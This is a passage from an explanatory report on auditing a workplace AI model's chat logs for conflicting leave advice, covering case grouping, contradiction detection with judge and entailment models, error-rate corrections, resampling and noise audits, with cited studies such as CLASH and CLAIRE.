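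A test on workplace policies gives an idea of how much time this saves. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches an organization's policies for contradictions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 checked 490 pairs of clauses in 73 seconds, with ten requests running in parallel. At that speed, it would need about 32 hours to check 780,000 pairs and almost four years to check 800 million.

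Real groups will vary in size. If 2,000 managers ask about the same kind of leave in December, their group contains almost two million pairs. The program can avoid most of these comparisons by first merging records whose recommendation, limit and conditions are identical. If the 2,000 answers come in five versions, only ten pairs of versions remain. A model should still read a few full answers from each version, because a record may be missing something that was in the answer.

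### What grouping misses

The program never compares two similar cases if it puts them into different groups. This can happen when one manager writes "carry over leave" and another writes "probation entitlements", or when the model enters the wrong contract type.

Small errors add up because both records in a pair have to be right. Clio, Anthropic's system for summarizing conversations, put 94% of its test conversations in the right category. At that rate, both records in a pair would be in the right category 88% of the time if errors are independent. Clio sorted conversations into only 20 categories, whereas an advice record needs a topic and several facts. If the model gets the topic and each of four facts right 97% of the time, again with independent errors, 86% of records will be entirely right, but only 74% of pairs.

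The company can check the grouping with its planted questions because it knows the facts behind them. The auditor runs those test conversations through the program and counts how often it groups different wordings of the same case together. If the program splits 20 versions of the leave question into three groups, the topics are too narrow or the model is getting a fact wrong.

A second check searches the whole log, regardless of group, for the answers most similar to each record. Sami and colleagues used this kind of search to choose which clauses to compare. For each clause, a model first wrote a sentence explaining what the clause does and whom it applies to, because a clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing. For a university's regulations, the search's top 20 results included 74% of the test contradictions without this added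 sentence and 98% with it. For a local government's policies, the share barely changed, from 80% to 81%.

Keeping the 25 closest matches for each of 40,000 answers would give at most a million pairs, about as many as grouping leaves. Conflicts found only by this search show which groups the program should have merged. The search can also miss conflicts, and Sami and colleagues point out that a pair missed at this stage never reaches the model that makes the final decision.

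### Four ways to compare answers

The simplest comparison counts shared words, but it works badly for long answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* reports how a small model answered reworded questions that call for long explanations. Its answers scored 8.6 out of 100 for consistency by word overlap, but 62.8 when another model judged whether they conveyed the same information. An auditor who relied on word overlap would see disagreement between almost all such answers, even when they conveyed the same information.

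**Embedding similarity** compares meaning more directly, using embeddings, the lists of numbers Clio uses to form its clusters. It is useful for grouping, but it can't reliably separate agreement from contradiction. "Unused leave carries over during probation" and "Unused leave does not carry over during probation" are about the same subject and use almost the same words, so their embeddings will probably be close together.

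A search can also miss a contradiction when the two answers are not similar enough. Sami and colleagues observed that a contradicting clause often ranked just below the closest matches. They therefore had a model invent a contradiction of each clause and ranked the search results partly by their similarity to it. On the local government's policies, this raised the share of contradictions found in the top 20 results from 81% to 88%. For the sales manager's answer, the invented contradiction might be "Unused leave lapses during probation", which closely resembles what the assistant told the logistics manager.

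**Entailment** means that one text supports another. An entailment model classifies whether the first text in a pair supports the second, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. "Employees on probation may carry over five days" supports "Some leave carries over during probation", contradicts "All leave lapses during probation" and is neutral toward "Managers approve leave requests". The order matters, because "Some leave carries over" does not support "Five days carry over". Two answers mean the same thing if each supports the other.

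Small entailment models take little compute to run, but they usually compare two passages without the surrounding text. An answer might state a general rule in one sentence and an exception for probation in the next. A model given only the first sentence could flag a conflict with another answer, even though the second sentence resolves it.

**Semantic entropy** measures how divided a whole group of answers is. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023 to measure a model's uncertainty. They asked a model one question several times, used entailment to group the answers that meant the same, and measured how the answers were spread across the groups. If each answer counts equally, the formula is:

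H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k, and Σ sums over all meanings. Suppose 30 of 40 managers hear that leave carries over and 10 hear that it lapses. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so H = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81. The table gives other values.

| Answers to 40 like cases | Semantic entropy | Conflicting pairs, out of 780 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 "carries over" | 0 | 0 |
| 39 "carries over", 1 "lapses" | 0.17 | 39 |
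| 30 "carries over", 10 "lapses" | 0.81 | 300 |
| 20 "carries over", 20 "lapses" | 1.00 | 400 |
| 28 "five days", 10 "lapses", 2 "ten days" | 1.08 | 356 |

Semantic entropy is convenient for ranking groups for closer inspection, but a low score does not justify ignoring a group. The group with a single "lapses" answer scores only 0.17, yet one employee may have lost leave. The last group scores higher than an even split although it has fewer conflicting pairs, because entropy rises with the number of different meanings. The formula also gives no extra weight to dangerous differences. Kuhn and colleagues repeated one question, but the answers in a log come from different users at different times, so a high score does not show that the model was uncertain.

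**A judge model** is a language model that decides whether two answers conflict. It is slower than the other methods, but it can take the list of material facts into account. It should receive both advice records, the relevant parts of the conversations, and a note of what each fact changes. Based on Sami and colleagues' definition of a contradiction, the judge should determine whether there is a situation to which both answers apply and, if so, whether someone in that situation could follow both.

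For the sales and logistics managers, the judge should output "yes" and then "no". For the sales and finance managers, it should report that the answers apply to different situations, because the finance manager's employee works in Country B. Given only the answers, the judge would probably treat "five days" and "ten days" as a conflict.

The judge should also point to the sentences that conflict. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, argue that a system that detects an inconsistency but cannot show the evidence does not help its user. Their system asks a model to find inconsistent sentences in a document, removes them, and repeats until the model finds no more. It then filters out flagged sentences that are not really inconsistent. This generally found the right evidence better than the other prompting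 methods they tried. They tested it on single documents and older models, but it could also help when two answers differ on both the number of days and the need for approval.

Comparing answers two at a time will miss some conflicts even if the judge is perfect. Suppose one answer says that carry-over requests are due by December 15, another that managers can submit them only after the December payroll, and a third that the payroll runs on December 20. Any two of these could be true, but not all three. An imperfect judge will miss other conflicts too. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that its method for removing inconsistent statements leaves a consistent set if the model judging them never makes a mistake. If the model does make mistakes, the proof covers only the conflicts that the method found.

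### CLAIRE's test on Wikipedia

CLAIRE is the closest tested system for searching a large collection of text and showing people possible contradictions. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues built it for Wikipedia and describe it in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025).

CLAIRE starts from a factual claim. It searches Wikipedia for related passages, checks whether they contradict the claim, and uses the results to choose the next search. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ, or have a model explain a technical term. After at most ten steps, it scores the claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and shows the evidence to a person.

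Semnani and colleagues tested CLAIRE on 478 claims that people had checked, of which 196 contradicted something else on Wikipedia. Its AUROC was 75.1%, which means it gives a randomly chosen inconsistent claim a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one about 75% of the time. Random scores would achieve 50%. A simpler system that searched once and then made one decision reached 73.0%, so CLAIRE's repeated searching added little.

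CLAIRE was more useful when it assisted people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. The study was small, and Semnani and colleagues had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. CLAIRE might help a reviewer less with a log in which conflicts are rare.

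Conflicting answers are harder to find in a conversation log than in Wikipedia. Two contradictory answers about leave can both be right if the employees work in different countries, unlike two contradictory claims about when a duke received a title. Chat messages also leave out far more context than encyclopedia articles do. Even on Wikipedia, CLAIRE sometimes compared claims about different periods because neither gave a date, and it confused people who shared a name. The Wikipedia editors could open any page to check a claim, but a company can't let its reviewers read staff conversations so freely.

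A log has the advantage of repetition. Wikipedia may state a fact only twice, but the assistant may answer the same leave question 40 times, so the program can check whether a contradictory answer is an exception or part of an even split. Numbers are a good place to start because they accounted for 54.7% of the inconsistencies that Semnani and colleagues collected, and a program can compare the number fields in two advice records without a judge model.

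### Stronger results on workplace policies

Sami and colleagues' 2026 system did much better, on material closer to workplace advice. They tested it on a local government's personnel policies, a university's personnel regulations and a set of confidentiality agreements. A small model screened the pairs the search found, and a larger one read each remaining pair with the five clauses before and after it.

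The table shows the results on the local government's policies, into which the researchers had inserted 100 contradictions.

| Method for the final decision | Contradictions found, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | 62 | 41 |
| GPT-5.1, two clauses alone | 81 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1, with surrounding clauses | 76 | 5 |
| Phi-4, with surrounding clauses | 65 | 9 |

Giving GPT-5.1 the surrounding text made it miss five more real contradictions but removed 24 false alarms, mostly by showing exceptions to a general rule. This suggests that a judge checking a conversation log should see the earlier turns as well as the answer.

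Sami and colleagues summarize such results with an F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of contradictions found. The best score on each collection was between 0.840 and 0.921, while the entailment models scored between 0.330 and 0.611. Models asked to read a whole policy and list its contradictions found more than 90% of them, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions they reported were real. Simply giving a model a month of conversations and asking for conflicts would probably fail in the same way.

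When the model could run its own searches while judging a pair, its best F1 score on the local government's policies fell from 0.840 to 0.690. An organization can therefore start with a model that reads two records and their context once, without running searches.

Phi-4's result matters for privacy because the researchers ran this small model on their own machines, and an organization could use something similar without sending conversations to a supplier. However, the model depended heavily on context. When it was given only the two clauses, it judged every pair it received to be a contradiction, in both the local government's and the university's documents.

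These scores are probably higher than they would be on a conversation log. The researchers wrote the contradictions in the two sets of personnel documents themselves, and they did not count some mismatches involving the inserted clauses as false alarms. On the local government's policies, the larger models found 82% to 94% of contradictions within a single document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. The lower range is more relevant because conflicting answers to two managers are always in different conversations.

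The system found five contradictions that nobody had inserted, three in the university's regulations and two in the US Defense Department's policies for civilian staff. One university regulation denies employees without permanent status the right to file a grievance over dismissal, while another lets them file one if the university misapplies a regulation. An employee and a manager who each asked about this could easily get opposite answers.

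### Conditional answers

Many good answers are conditional. Suppose the assistant tells one manager that leave carries over if the manager approves it, and tells another that leave lapses during probation but carries over with approval afterward. The program can compare these answers by working out what each implies for particular cases.

| Case | First answer | Second answer | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
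| On probation, manager approves | Carries over | Lapses | Yes |
| On probation, manager refuses | Lapses | Lapses | No |
| Past probation, manager approves | Carries over | Carries over | No |
| Past probation, manager refuses | Lapses | Lapses | No |

If both employees are on probation, the managers have received conflicting advice, because one can save the employee's leave and the other believes nobody can. If both have passed probation, the advice about them is consistent, but the program should still report the disagreement between the two answers at a lower priority, since the next manager may ask about someone on probation.

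The record must also include any condition in the question. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026), an audit of nine public tests of how well AI systems apply written rules, describes two questions about a worker called Lucy who has a grievance meeting. The policy lets a colleague or union representative accompany her. It also allows a family member or an adviser from a charity, if her employer's procedure permits it.

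One question is who can accompany Lucy. The correct answer lists four people, the last two only if the employer's policy allows it. The other question is who else can come, apart from a colleague or union representative, if the policy allows it. The correct answer lists only the last two people and needs no condition because the question already includes it. A program that compared only the answers would find two different lists and a missing condition, although both answers are correct. The test's answer key wrongly lists all four people for the second question.

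### Missing facts

If a manager never mentions probation, the model should record it as "not stated" and must not guess. Two records marked "not stated" can go into the same group. If their answers conflict, the assistant gave different advice on the same information, even if it should have asked both managers for more.

A record with a missing fact may also match several groups. The program can compare the record with those for employees on probation, but should mark any disagreement as a possible conflict. The auditor can then ask the assistant the question with and without the fact.

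Sometimes the assistant answers one manager and asks the other a question. Xiao and Cai found a similar pair in one of the tests they audited. The two items had identical questions, rules and dialogue and differed only in a hidden note, but the answer key gave "No" for one and a request for clarification for the other. In a company's log, a pair like this would be evidence that the assistant asks for missing facts only some of the time. The program should report it separately from pairs in which one manager got a yes and the other a no, because the manager who was asked a question has not yet received any advice.

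Xiao and Cai find such pairs by grouping identical inputs and looking for different outputs, which is an easy first step for any log. In another test, this method revealed 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, covering 780 records. Xiao and Cai did not conclude that all of these were errors. The inputs were summaries, and a summary may have left out a detail that separated two cases. Advice records carry the same risk. If the model drops the contract type from one record, a justified difference in advice will look like a conflict, so the judge should check the original conversation before the program reports anything.

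### Advice that changes over time

An assistant may reverse its advice within a conversation. Suppose it tells a logistics manager that unused leave expires. The manager objects that a colleague was told otherwise, and the assistant apologizes and says five days can carry over. The record should include both answers and the manager's objection.

How to treat the change depends on what the manager wrote. If the manager added that the employee had passed probation, the two answers are about different cases. If the manager only objected, the assistant gave conflicting answers to the same case, and a manager who didn't object would have received only the first. The program should normally compare the last answer with other people's, because that is the advice the user ended up with. But it should also keep the first, since you can't tell from the log whether the manager had already acted on it.

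People also return to a question in a new conversation. The user code lets the program link the two conversations, so it does not count one person who received both answers as two people who disagree.

For each record, the program should also look up which version of the policy governs the employee's leave, using a register of policies with their start and end dates. The date of the question is not enough to identify the version, because two managers who ask on the same day in January may need different versions if one is asking about leave from the previous year and the other about the coming year. If the conversation does not show which year the manager means, the program should record the policy version as "not stated".

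A correction to the assistant creates a different pattern. If the company fixes a faulty document on December 10, the assistant may always answer "lapses" before that date and "carries over" afterward, although the policy never changed. These answers conflict, and people who received the earlier one may need help. But the program should label the conflict as possibly fixed if only one answer has appeared since the correction. A group in which both answers still appear is more urgent.

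### The US Social Security Administration

Part of this procedure has a precedent in decisions made by people. About 1,500 judges hear appeals from people whom the US Social Security Administration has denied disability benefits. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, observed that these judges approved claims at very different rates and took this as a sign that they were deciding claims inconsistently. Different rates alone can't prove inconsistency, because one judge may receive stronger claims than another.

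The agency's Appeals Council, which reviews the judges' decisions, began by collecting better records. Staff had previously written their analysis of each case in free text. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that council members mapped the agency's policy as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. They then built forms with more than 500 questions, and reviewers answered the ones that applied to each case. These forms served the same purpose for disability decisions as advice records do for an assistant's answers.

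Analysts used correlations, regression and clustering to search this data for anomalies. When they found a suspicious pattern, lawyers reviewed a sample of at least 60 cases and studied a smaller number in depth. They agreed on their findings and reported them to senior managers. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) says that nearly all the errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable result. The agency used the findings to improve its training and clarify its policies.

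The best-documented use of clustering, one of the agency's tools, was to sort pending appeals into small batches of similar cases so that staff could work through them together. Glaze and colleagues report that this appeared to save time and reduce the need to redo faulty work, although the agency did it for only a limited period. Seeing similar cases side by side might also have helped staff notice inconsistent decisions, but none of these accounts describes a search for pairs of similar cases with opposite outcomes. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) still describe the agency as using AI to flag possible errors and to batch similar claims.

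The agency also had trouble capturing material facts. *Government by Algorithm* (2020) explains that the clustering relied on a few basic features, such as the claimant's age, impairment and state. Some managers were reluctant to use it because it left out the legal issues, which were hard to extract from the text of the decisions. Language models can now extract such details much more easily, so a company can try to include them when it clusters the conversations in its chat log.

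The evidence that the agency's methods worked is fairly weak. Ray and Glaze helped to build the systems they describe, and *Government by Algorithm* found that the agency had not explained how it measured the improvements it reported. The focused reviews of 60 or more cases did not change the decisions in those cases. A company that followed this example exactly would correct its assistant but not restore the leave that the logistics employee lost.

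### Published audits

No organization appears to have published an audit comparing the answers its own assistant gave to different users. The error rates from Company M's chatbots, the New York City Comptroller's questions to MyCity and Bloomberg's pilot all concern the quality of individual answers, even where the auditors noticed inconsistencies. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) has a similar aim, testing whether a chatbot serves speakers of different dialects equally well. But its auditors send the chatbot, or a copy of it, several versions of their own prompts, with repeats, rather than using a log of real conversations.

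Some organizations may have made such comparisons without publishing them, since a company has little reason to reveal evidence that it gave its staff conflicting advice. The results on Wikipedia and workplace policies are the best available guide to how well the comparison step would work. Nobody has published a test of all six steps together on real conversations.

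## Estimating how common conflicts are

Suppose the program compares all 780,000 pairs of like cases in one month of the company's log, and the judge model flags 45,630 of them (5.85%) as conflicts. The share of pairs that actually conflict could be as low as 1%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real conflicts it flags, and its specificity is the share of consistent pairs it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 1% of pairs really conflict, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 5% of consistent pairs.

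| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 7,020 | 780 | 7,800 |
| No conflict | 38,610 | 733,590 | 772,200 |
| Total | 45,630 | 734,370 | 780,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged pairs are real conflicts. The judge is fairly accurate, but conflicts are so rare that most flags come from the 5% of consistent pairs it wrongly flags. If 20% of pairs conflicted, 82% of the same judge's flags would be right.

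The number of flagged pairs is also a poor measure of progress. If the company eliminated half of the real conflicts, that number would fall by only 7%, to 42,315.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, the company can work backward from the flagged rate to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flags, real conflicts that the judge catches and consistent pairs that it flags by mistake:

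Flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the company's log, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, or 1%.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. The table keeps the flagged rate at 5.85% and the sensitivity at 90%.

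| Judge's false-alarm rate | Estimated rate of conflict |
|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 6.0% | −0.2% |

If the judge wrongly flags 5.5% of consistent pairs instead of 5%, the estimate falls by more than half. At 6%, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a real rate. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. A sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would make the estimate 1.1%.

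Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether AI-recommended items were in a catalog. For one catalog, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three hand-labeled items, and three of the four corrected estimates fell below zero.

The company would therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, an estimate of 1% would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points if the company hand-checked 500 consistent pairs. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 9,900. Hand-checking 1,500 pairs chosen at random from the whole log, without a judge, would give the same half-point margin. Lee and colleagues find that a judge improves on human checking only for some combinations of the true rate and the judge's error rates.

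Error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler scores each judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the denominator in the correction and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers and 0.09 when marking the other's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

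The company could make the same mistake if it changed the assistant's model but reused the judge's error rates from last quarter. It might conclude that conflicts had become rarer when the judge was only missing more of them.

### Checking a random sample by hand

Reviewers can avoid most of these problems by checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged pairs. Suppose they check 500 flagged pairs and find 77 real conflicts, then check 1,000 unflagged pairs and find one. Flagged pairs make up 5.85% of all pairs, so they contribute 5.85% × 77/500, or 0.90%, to the estimated conflict rate. Unflagged pairs contribute 94.15% × 1/1,000, or 0.09%. The total is about 1.0%, and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.6%. This method needs no assumption about the judge's error rates.

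An estimate of how common conflicts are has to account for the pairs that the detector didn't flag. When Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, it flagged 44 (6.3%), and people confirmed 23 of those as inconsistent (3.3% of the 700). The researchers present 3.3% as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some inconsistencies. If 2% of the 656 unflagged facts were also inconsistent, the true rate would be about 5.1%.

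A judge can also miss nearly everything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, its automated quality check reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When nothing is flagged, no correction can recover the true rate. The cause was partly bad design. In a later set of conversations, the judge often described defects in its notes but had no suitable category for them, and the check that decided whether a conversation passed ignored its scores. A company should make sure that its judge can record every grade of conflict it cares about and that the final count includes them.

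The closest example to an audit of advice comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms of the same papers to see how often reviewers made the same point. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 found 61 of the 70 matches and wrongly reported matches in 3 of the other 94 pairs. When the criticisms came from two different human reviewers, it reported matches in about 6% of pairs. Correcting for its errors reduced this to 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 7.7%. Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out a rate close to zero despite having tens of thousands of pairs, largely because they knew GPT-5.4's error rates only roughly. They also had to assume that these error rates applied to pairs from two human reviewers, because the 164 pairs included none of that kind.

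Hand-checking is harder for a company because its reviewers can't freely open staff conversations. The privacy officer could approve one random sample in advance. Reviewers would then read only the advice records and the sentences that support them, with names removed, inside the restricted system. If that is unacceptable, the company can measure the judge's error rates on planted conversations. These are tidier than real ones, so the company should publish its estimate as a wide range rather than a single figure.

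### Unsteady judges and reviewers

Judge models can change their verdicts when they repeat the same comparison. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, September 2026) tested four judge models by having them choose the better of two chatbot answers, ten times for each pair, at temperature zero. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one of the tests.

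These changes largely averaged out, and no chatbot's overall win or loss against the standard opponent changed between runs. If the same holds for conflicts, a second run of the company's judge would flag somewhat different pairs but produce a similar total. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for published rankings. That many runs would also help an auditor identify borderline pairs, but they will not expose a mistake the judge makes every time.

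Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, found mistakes of that kind. They had four judges read 3,822 chatbot responses to questions such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, and decide whether each response pointed to one of the two people or to neither. Ryu and colleagues then added typing errors to about 30% of the words. The weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its verdict from "neither" to one of the people 240 times, and in the opposite direction twice. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 30 and 24, a difference that could be due to chance.

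Typing errors could therefore increase a weak judge's false alarms. A company that runs a small judge on its own machines to protect privacy should add typing errors to some planted conversations and check whether the judge flags more of them. Otherwise the company might report more conflicts among staff who write less fluently, even if the assistant advises them just as consistently.

Human reviewers disagree too, so an estimate can depend on how many of them must confirm each case. Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025), in *Offscript*, used a model to find conversations in which a chatbot broke its user's standing instructions, then had two experts review the flagged conversations. Both experts confirmed a violation in 22.2% of them, and at least one did in 48.1%.

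Clark and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 for the two experts. Kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so these experts achieved 38% of the possible improvement over chance. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10% of pairs as conflicts. By chance, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82% of pairs. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

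Kappa can also be low when reviewers mostly agree, if one verdict is much more common than the other. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of experts agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.28 because they rated most criticisms correct. An audit should therefore publish both the agreement rate and kappa. Two reviewers should grade each pair separately before a third settles their disagreements, and the report should show how the estimate changes if only unanimous verdicts count.

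### Pairs that share a user

If 39 of 40 managers get the same answer and one gets a conflicting answer, all 39 conflicting pairs include that one answer, so the assistant may have made only one mistake. Pairs are also related when they come from the same conversation or from one manager who asked five times.

A formula that treats the 780 pairs in this group as independent gives a conflict rate of 5% with a margin of error of 1.5 points. That is far too confident, because the figure depends on one person. Resampling by user gives a more honest range:

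1. Draw users at random from the log, returning each to the pool after the draw, until the sample has as many users as the original. Some users will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all of a user's answers each time that user is drawn.
3. Recalculate the conflict rate, leaving out pairs that compare a user with a copy of the same user.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

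For the group of 40 managers, the range is 0% to about 15%, because the manager with the unusual answer is missing from more than a third of the samples and appears several times in others. The range of 0.7% to 1.6% in the earlier example is also too narrow if many of the checked pairs share users.

If the estimate relies on the judge's error rates, each repetition should vary those rates too. Kim and colleagues did this 10,000 times, resampling whole papers because criticisms of the same paper are related.

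The right unit of analysis is sometimes the topic rather than the user. If an outdated handbook page misleads everyone who asks about leave, 200 users provide evidence of only one fault. A company that wants to predict the conflict rate on other subjects should therefore resample whole topics. Ryu and colleagues faced this problem because their 3,822 responses came from only 42 questions. When they counted by question, the weakest judge still changed more verdicts from "neither" to a person than from a person to "neither" on 41 of the 42 questions, and the other question was a tie.

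### Pairs in conflict and people affected

The share of pairs in conflict is a poor guide to how many people received conflicting advice. The table shows two ways in which 1% of the company's pairs could conflict. In both, the log has 1,000 groups of 40 answers, and the answers within each of the other groups agree.

| | 200 groups split 39 to 1 | 26 groups split 30 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting pairs | 7,800 (1%) | 7,800 (1%) |
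| Groups with a conflict | 200 (20%) | 26 (2.6%) |
| Answers that conflict with at least one other | 8,000 (20%) | 1,040 (2.6%) |
| Answers in the minority | 200 (0.5%) | 260 (0.65%) |

The first column could be described as either "20% of answers conflict with a colleague's" or "0.5% of answers are out of line." Ayyagari's results show a similar gap. On one test, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed 4.9% of the time, but 12.5% of the comparisons received more than one verdict over ten runs.

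To count the people affected, the company should use the user codes to find everyone who received an answer that specialists later judged wrong. It can't rely on counting those who received the less common answer, because that answer may be right. It should also count the employees whom the advice concerned, since the person who loses leave because of a wrong answer is usually not the person who asked.

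The number of people affected grows with time even if the conflict rate stays the same. The company's 8,000 staff each receive an average of five pieces of advice a month. If 0.5% of answers are wrong, independently of each other, someone who receives 60 in a year has a 26% chance of getting at least one that is wrong.

Popular questions can also dominate the share of pairs that conflict, because a single group of 2,000 answers contains more pairs than 1,000 groups of 40 combined. The company should instead calculate the conflict rate within each group and average those rates, weighted by the number of answers in each group. This estimates the chance that a user's answer would conflict with the one given to a randomly chosen colleague who had a similar case.

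### A noise audit of the assistant

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein proposed studying such differences among human professionals with a noise audit, in which an organization gives the same cases to several people and measures how much their judgments vary. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarizes the terms for these differences. Level noise is a steady difference between people, such as one doctor always marking out larger areas for radiation than others do. Pattern noise is a difference in how people handle particular cases. It includes occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue.

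An organization can adapt this to a shared assistant by treating groups of users as if they were different advisers. It puts planted questions to the assistant through each group's accounts, several times each, and divides the variation into three parts:

Total variance = steady difference between groups + difference particular to a group and case + run-to-run variation

Each part is an average squared distance, so the parts can be added together. Suppose the auditor asks how many days of leave an employee may carry over. The correct answer is five in Country A and ten in Country B. The auditor asks about each country twice from each account.

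| | Sales account | Logistics account | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6 and 8 | 2 and 4 | 5 |
| Country B | 10 and 12 | 8 and 10 | 10 |

In Country A, the sales account's average is two days above the overall average, and the logistics account's is two days below. In Country B, they are one day above and one day below. Across the two countries, the accounts therefore differ from the overall average by a steady 1.5 days in each direction, which gives a variance of 1.5², or 2.25. Each country differs from that 1.5 days by half a day, which adds 0.5², or 0.25. Each individual answer is one day from the average for its account and country, which adds 1. The total variance is 3.5, so a typical error is the square root of that, about 1.9 days.

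About 64% of the variance comes from consistent differences between accounts, 7% from the combination of account and country, and 29% from variation between runs. The average answer is exactly right in both countries, so an auditor who checked only the average would find no problem. With only two runs per combination, some of the apparent difference between accounts could be due to chance. A real audit needs more runs, more cases, and a statistical method that subtracts the share due to chance.

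The same method works for yes-or-no answers if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The chance that two independent answers differ is then twice the variance. If the sales and logistics accounts again get a yes 90% and 60% of the time, two users who are each equally likely to come from either group will get different answers 37.5% of the time. Variation between runs accounts for 33 of those percentage points, and the difference between groups accounts for the other 4.5. Giving both groups the same odds of a yes would therefore remove little of the disagreement.

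### Comparing the assistant with human advisers

Human advisers disagree too, so a company could reasonably argue that its assistant only has to be more consistent than the people it replaced. People are often inconsistent. In 2007, one immigration judge in New York denied 91.6% of asylum claims while a colleague denied 9.5%, according to TRAC, a research organization that analyzes US government records. If both had decided the same claims at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 82% of them. TRAC also found gaps of 83 percentage points between judges in Newark and 80 in Boston.

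As with the disability appeals judges, these gaps show inconsistency only if the judges heard similar cases. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* explains that random assignment within a court should give each judge an equivalent mix of cases once they have heard enough. Comparing judges in different courts is less fair because their cases differ. In TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, judges denied 93% of claims from Guatemalans whose best language was Kekchi, but 57% of claims from those who spoke Mam.

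Even within one court, the largest gap is between the two most different judges, not a typical pair. Denial rates can also hide disagreement, since two judges who each deny half of their claims might agree on every case or on none.

A better comparison is between two groups of people who judge the same case. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees separately review about 10% of its submissions. Kim and colleagues report that in both years, one committee rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. In their own study, criticisms from two different AI models matched in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. This suggests that AI reviewers are more alike, but not that they contradict each other less, because reviewers who raise different problems can both be right.

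None of these figures is a fair benchmark for questions about leave, because asylum claims and research papers require far more judgment than most company policies do. A fair test would put the same questions to the assistant and to the people who would otherwise answer them. For example, the company could write 30 cases and put each to five personnel officers and to the assistant through five accounts, which gives 300 pairs of answers from the officers and 300 from the assistant. The officers should know that they will be tested but not which questions belong to the test, and they should be free to consult the manual as usual.

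Reviewers should compare advice records rather than the original answers, so that writing style does not reveal which advice came from the assistant. They should grade conflicts on the same scale for both sources, count referrals and refusals separately, and check correctness as well as consistency. Uncertainty estimates should use a sample size of 30 questions rather than 300 pairs.

The company should also compare how many people each source advises. If the assistant answers 40,000 questions a month and the personnel office used to answer 2,000, the assistant could have half the office's error rate and still give wrong advice ten times as often.

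## Finding the cause of a conflict and correcting it

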